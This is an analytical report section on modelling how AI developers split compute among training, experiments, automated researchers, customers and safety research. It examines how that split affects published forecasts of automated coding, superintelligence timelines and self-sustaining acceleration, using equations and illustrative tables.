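All the compute in Tadepalli's model runs automated researchers, and he leaves a joint choice among the three uses to future research. Part of that choice is easy to illustrate. Suppose the output of his research tasks counts as labour and combines with experiments in the CES function used earlier, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5 throughout. Let $q$ be the number of human researchers that one unit of compute can replace on the automated tasks. Below the threshold, the best division is

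$$\frac{K}{E} = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{q}}$$

The best share of research compute for automated researchers rises as AI learns to do more tasks and falls as efficiency ($q$) increases. If $q$ is 9 and AI learns to do 50 per cent of tasks instead of 20 per cent, the share rises from 6 to 14 per cent. If $q$ then increases to 100 and AI learns no new tasks, the share falls to 5 per cent.

In this example, the ratio must eventually fall, because the automated share of tasks can't exceed 100 per cent but efficiency can keep growing. At Tadepalli's baseline rate of efficiency growth, the ratio would fall by about 37 per cent a year if the automated share stayed constant. The share would have to grow by 58 per cent a year to offset this, which a developer that had already automated half its research tasks couldn't sustain for two years. But if the compute needed for experiments fell as fast as the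 compute needed for AI labour, the ratio would equal $\alpha$ and would rise until AI could do every task.

The model can't be used after that point, because it assumes people always keep some tasks. It also doesn't specify how much training compute is needed to raise $\alpha$. If automating the remaining tasks requires a much larger training run, a developer that moves chips from training to experiments could delay automation and have less use for research inference in the meantime. Dean avoids this problem by assuming that further training of an existing model can produce a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, while training's share of compute falls by half.

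## How much estimates of acceleration depend on the division

In Dean's projection, the leading company halves training's share of its compute between 2024 and the end of 2027. He could be wrong about that or any other share. An error might only make the forecast rate of progress too high or too low, but it would be much more serious if it changed whether progress is forecast to keep speeding up without extra chips or staff.

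### Pace and self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if software efficiency grows faster when its level is higher, with outside inputs such as staff and compute held fixed. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that a developer always gives a fraction $x$ of its research compute, $M$, to experiments and the rest to automated researchers. In the Cobb-Douglas case, software efficiency grows at the rate

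$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta M^{\lambda}\left(\frac{x^{\gamma}(1-x)^{1-\gamma}}{c^{1-\gamma}}\right)^{\lambda} A^{\lambda(1-\gamma)-\beta}$$

The exponent of $A$ determines whether progress accelerates, and it doesn't contain $x$. Changing the share therefore makes the same progress happen faster or slower, as in Forethought's simulation. If a bad split cuts the growth rate by a third, every milestone takes one and a half times as long to reach, but progress that would have accelerated still does.

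This separation fails at other elasticities of substitution. With AI doing all the research, 1 per cent better software gives the developer 1 per cent more labour, which raises research effort by

$$\varepsilon_K = \frac{(1-\gamma)L^{\rho}}{\gamma E^{\rho}+(1-\gamma)L^{\rho}}$$

per cent. Progress accelerates if $\lambda\varepsilon_K$ is greater than $\beta$. Labour and experiment compute both appear in $\varepsilon_K$, so the division now affects the condition itself.

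Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.3, so progress accelerates if $\varepsilon_K$ is above 0.5. Experiments and labour have equal weights, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and one unit of compute runs $A$ researchers. The table shows the growth rate of software relative to its starting value with a 20 per cent share for automated researchers.

| Share for automated researchers | $A = 1$ | $A = 4$ | $A = 20$ | $A = 100$ | Progress accelerates until |
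|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.66 | $A = 19$ |
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.14 | 0.96 | 0.64 | $A = 4$ |
| 50% | 1.31 | 1.14 | 0.78 | 0.49 | It never accelerates |

The developer with a 5 per cent share accelerates for the longest, but only because it starts with so few researchers that better software helps it a lot. Its growth rate stays below the 20 per cent developer's until $A$ reaches about 76. A developer that divides its compute badly can therefore look more explosive than one that divides it well, even while making slower progress.

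No constant share keeps the acceleration going in this example, because $\varepsilon_K$ falls towards zero as labour becomes plentiful. With an elasticity of 2, progress instead slows until $A$ reaches 19 with the 5 per cent share, or 4 with the 20 per cent share, and then accelerates. The share therefore affects when acceleration starts or stops, while the elasticity determines whether progress eventually accelerates or slows. The timing could still matter a lot, because a developer might run out of improvements to find before the acceleration begins.

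If a developer divides research compute optimally, automated researchers' share equals $\varepsilon_K$, so progress accelerates if that share is greater than $\beta/\lambda$, which is one half in this example. If labour and experiments are complements, the optimal share for automated researchers falls as software improves, and progress eventually stops accelerating even if the developer always divides compute optimally. If better software reduces the compute needed for experiments at the same rate as the compute needed for AI labour, as Davidson argued, both inputs grow together and constant shares again affect only the pace of progress.

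### What a larger training share buys

Doubling the training share doubles effective compute once. When software efficiency triples each year, it doubles in about 7.6 months, so the larger share provides the same gain as 7.6 months of software progress. If research were five times as fast, software progress would provide that gain in only a month and a half.

The developer has to take that compute from something else. If it raises training from 20 to 40 units by cutting research from 80 to 60, research effort falls by a quarter, and with $\lambda$ at 0.5 the growth rate of software falls by 13 per cent. If software had been improving threefold a year, the lost progress would take almost five years to cancel the gain from training. At five times that pace, it would take less than one year. The loss builds up more slowly if ideas get harder to find, because the developer with worse software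 has easier improvements left to make.

A better model also helps with research, but perhaps not by much at first. In METR's model, if AI can do half of research tasks, doubling its effective compute raises that share to between 54 and 61 per cent, depending on how quickly capability turns into automation. With the same staff and compute, research output would then rise by about 1 to 9 per cent. The AI Futures Model can give a larger gain because it includes research taste.

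### The cost of a wrong split

Small errors in the split between experiments and automated researchers reduce research effort only slightly, but larger errors reduce it much more. In the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights, the best split is 50–50, and a developer that chooses 40–60 loses 2 per cent of its research effort. It loses 8 per cent at 30–70, 20 per cent at 20–80, and more than half at 6–94.

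For small errors, the loss is approximately

$$\text{loss} \approx \frac{d^{2}}{2\sigma s(1-s)}$$

where $s$ is the best share for automated researchers and $d$ is the error in the share. Doubling the error makes the loss about four times as large. The same error costs more if the inputs are strong complements or if the best share is close to zero or one. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, for example, the 40–60 split loses 4 per cent instead of 2.

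The loss in pace is smaller still if researchers duplicate one another's work. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, losing 20 per cent of research effort means a year's software progress takes 13.4 months. Even with the 6–94 split, it takes only about 17 months.

But a share that is right today may become very wrong as software improves. The next table shows how much research effort a developer loses by always giving automated researchers 20 per cent of its research compute. The figures are for the case where the weights are equal and AI does all the research.

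| Elasticity of substitution | $A = 1$ | $A = 16$ | $A = 100$ | $A = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 0% | 7% | 18% |
| 0.87 | 23% | 13% | 7% | under 1% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 58% | 71% | 79% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the developer starts with too few automated researchers, has the right number at $A = 16$, and then has too many. After that point, the loss can never exceed 20 per cent, because at worst the developer wastes the fifth of its compute that runs the automated researchers. With an elasticity of 2, the developer misses most of the benefit of better AI, and the loss approaches 80 per cent.

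An optimal rule based on the wrong elasticity can be worse than a fixed share. At $A = 100$, a developer that believed the elasticity was 2 would give automated researchers 99 per cent of its research compute. If the true elasticity were 0.5, it would lose almost 99 per cent of its research effort. If it believed the elasticity was 0.5 and the true value were 2, it would give them 9 per cent and lose 84 per cent. A real developer would notice such a shortage and change the split, but a wrong elasticity in a takeoff model would go uncorrected. A modeller who is very unsure of the elasticity therefore has some reason to prefer a moderate fixed share.

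### Published sensitivity analyses

In the AI Futures team's sensitivity analysis, the arrival date of an Automated Coder depends especially on whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier than the last. It also depends on the present doubling time and on the time horizon an AI needs to automate coding. METR reports that changing the parameter for how much easier or harder the doublings get could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

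In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo reports that with his December 2025 parameters, the Automated Coder arrives in 2034 if time horizons follow a plain exponential trend, five years later than under his preferred trend. If he also assumes a doubling time of about four months, it arrives in 2030. Both changes are larger than the one-year delay from adding experiment compute to the group's earlier model.

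The time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence is most sensitive to how quickly AI's research taste improves with effective compute. The team lists six other parameters that could stretch this period to more than six and a half years. The first three are the distance from the best human researcher to an AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, the growth rate of software in 2024, and the gap in taste between median and top researchers. The fourth is the slowdown from having a tenth of the experiment compute. The list may not be in strict order of importance.

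None of these parameters is a share of compute, so the list doesn't show how the dates would change if the developer divided its chips differently. The experiment parameter comes closest, because it measures how much research would slow if experiments lost most of their compute. In the illustrative version of the AI Futures Model used earlier, cutting experiment compute tenfold lowers throughput by 55 per cent, and halving it lowers throughput by 20 per cent. An error in the share that leaves experiments with half the compute they need should therefore matter much less than a wrong assumption about time horizons.

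METR's model gives a similar ranking. The parameters that delay 99 per cent automation most are $\beta$, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and the increase in effective compute needed to automate more tasks. Raising $\beta$ to 0.9 moves the median date from 2032 to 2034. Kwa thinks both parameters would have to be unfavourable to push the date beyond 2036.

The relative weight of labour and compute has little effect on Kwa's dates. He explains that automation makes labour grow quickly and the developer's compute stock is growing quickly too, so it matters little which has the larger weight. This explanation doesn't apply when the stock is fixed, so his result doesn't show that the division of compute is unimportant.

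Suppose the combined exponent on labour and compute is 0.9, and effective labour grows 2.6-fold a year. If compute grows at the same rate, research output rises by 136 per cent a year whether labour's share of the exponent is 12 or 35 per cent. If compute stays constant, output rises by 11 per cent a year with the lower share and 35 per cent with the higher one. The small effect in METR's analysis therefore can't be assumed to hold in a software intelligence explosion.

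A share matters more in Davidson's model because the largest training run could still take a much larger share of world compute. At his growth rates without AI automation, effective compute would take 10 years to rise 10,000-fold if that share stayed constant, 7.5 years if it could rise tenfold and 5.7 years if it could rise 100-fold. The size of the increase needed still matters more than the share, since a 100-fold increase would take only two or three years.

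In his simulations, Davidson varied how much room there was for this increase. Estimates of how quickly compute and software are growing also matter a lot. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson's original settings predicted 2040 for AI that can do almost everything, and using newer data on compute and software growth moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

In Forethought's simulation, other uncertainties also have a larger effect than a moderate error in the division of compute. Davidson and Houlden estimate that AI software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI fully automates AI research, which they equate to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. Their range for $r$ includes values at which progress slows down and values at which it accelerates sharply, and no constant division could make that difference in their model.

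### How the unknown share enters the calibration

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress already meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They start with the return to research, which measures how much software progress a given increase in research effort sustains. If software efficiency grows at a steady rate, the return is

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}, \qquad g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K$$

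where $g_A$ and $g_R$ are the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. Each $S$ is an input's share of R&D spending, and each $g$ on the right is its growth rate, for staff ($L$), experiment compute ($E$) and research inference ($K$). The spending shares again stand in for elasticities. If a developer misjudges how much an input adds to research, its spending still reveals what it believes.

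The condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies this return by two other elasticities:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is how strongly capability responds to better software. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ at 6.5, so increasing effective compute about 2.7-fold adds 6.5 points to the index.

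They assume that software efficiency and research effort both grow threefold a year, so the return is 1. Progress then becomes self-sustaining if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so their model's condition would have been met if the newer version had made Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

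They roughly estimate that each point actually raised productivity by 9 per cent, assuming that a fourfold gain compounded evenly over 16 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive.

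Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also measures help with people's own tasks, and labour is only part of research effort. If labour had a weight of one-third in a Cobb-Douglas function, a fourfold gain in labour would raise research effort by about 3 per cent per point. But the gain was probably uneven, and recent models may add more per point than older ones did. If the whole gain had come over the last 8 points, each would have added 19 per cent to labour, which is above the threshold.

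Research inference enters the calculation through $g_R$. Cunningham and colleagues leave its growth out of their threefold figure because they expect its share of spending to be low, and because their estimate of software progress comes from 2024, before the recent surge. The next table shows two illustrative cases. In both, staff and experiment compute grow threefold a year, and so does software efficiency.

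| | Small share | Large share |
|---|---|---|
| Research inference as a share of R&D spending | 2% | 20% |
| Annual growth of research inference | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| Annual growth of research effort | 3.1-fold | 6-fold |
| Return to research | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gain in effort needed per ECI point | 16% | 25% |

In the large-share case, research effort grows much faster without producing faster software progress, so the estimated return is lower and the threshold is higher. This estimate could be misleading if researchers have only just started to use the extra inference. The formula assumes steady software growth, so it understates the return while software progress is still speeding up in response to new inputs. Software growth rates from 2024 should not be combined with inference growth rates from 2026.

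The same unknown share can also help estimate $\varepsilon_{R,C}$. A larger share raises this estimate, although it lowers the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the gain from better AI equals $\theta S_K$, where $\theta$ (their $\gamma$) measures how well a more capable model can replace a larger number of copies. Villalobos and Atkinson's figures imply a $\theta$ of about 0.15 to 0.3. One ECI point would then add at most 0.6 per cent to research effort in the small-share case and 6 per cent in the large-share case. Both gains are below the thresholds for their cases, but the feedback is about six times as strong in the large-share case, even with the lower return to research.

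With a return of 1, developers would have to spend at least half of their R&D budget on research inference to reach the 15 per cent threshold, even with $\theta$ at 0.3. With $\theta$ at 0.15, no share would be enough. These results are well below the 9 per cent estimate, perhaps because engineers overstate how much AI helps them, or because developers spend too little on research inference. The estimates behind $\theta$ are several years old and come from two studies of different tasks and models.

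Cunningham and colleagues' tentative conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining depends heavily on the estimate of software growth, more than on the inference share. They use threefold growth, an estimate for pre-training, but also cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole set of methods used to develop models. With research effort still growing threefold, the threshold would be about 13 per cent at 3.5-fold software growth and 7 per cent at tenfold. The 9 per cent estimate would exceed the threshold if software grew more than about sevenfold a year.

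Developers could settle some of this by publishing how much they spend on research inference. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest publishing total R&D spending alongside an index of input prices, which would show how fast research effort is growing without measuring each input separately. Chip prices have fallen quickly while wages have not, so each developer would have to construct its own index, and to do that it would still need to know how it divides its spending.

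### Customers, safety and capability research

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan groups training, experiments and research inference together as capability research. His scenario starts with an Automated Coder and ends with an AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive work. The developer takes 18 months to get from one to the other, with 50 per cent of its compute going to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers.

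The speed of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, so halving research's share makes progress 29 per cent slower at a given level of capability and total compute. Better AI also speeds up research, tenfold over the whole period, but the strength of that effect depends on capability, not on how compute is divided. In this model too, the size of a constant research share affects only the pace of progress.

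Gan considers a rule that cuts capability research from 50 to 7.7 per cent of compute. At a given time and level of capability, research is about two and a half times slower under the rule. But the whole period lasts 30 months, only two-thirds longer than without the rule, because the developer's compute doubles every six months, which makes up for much of the smaller share. If the stock of compute were fixed, the period would be about two and a half times as long.

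Growth in compute can make up for a much smaller share. A developer that starts a year late has four times as much compute, so it can follow the original path with 12.5 per cent of its chips instead of 50. Every milestone then arrives exactly a year late, and the developer can use the rest of its compute for customers or safety research.

Moving compute from customers to safety research leaves the dates unchanged, because capability research keeps the same share. Gan's equations imply that moving another five percentage points from capability research to safety research would cause a delay of less than three weeks. Moving all the customers' compute to capability research would shorten the 18 months to about 14.6.

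These figures come from assumptions and the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan does not present them as estimates. In the model, the developer's compute grows at the same rate whether or not it serves customers. A real company that stopped serving customers would lose revenue that helps pay for its chips, so the 14.6-month figure probably overstates how much time it could save.
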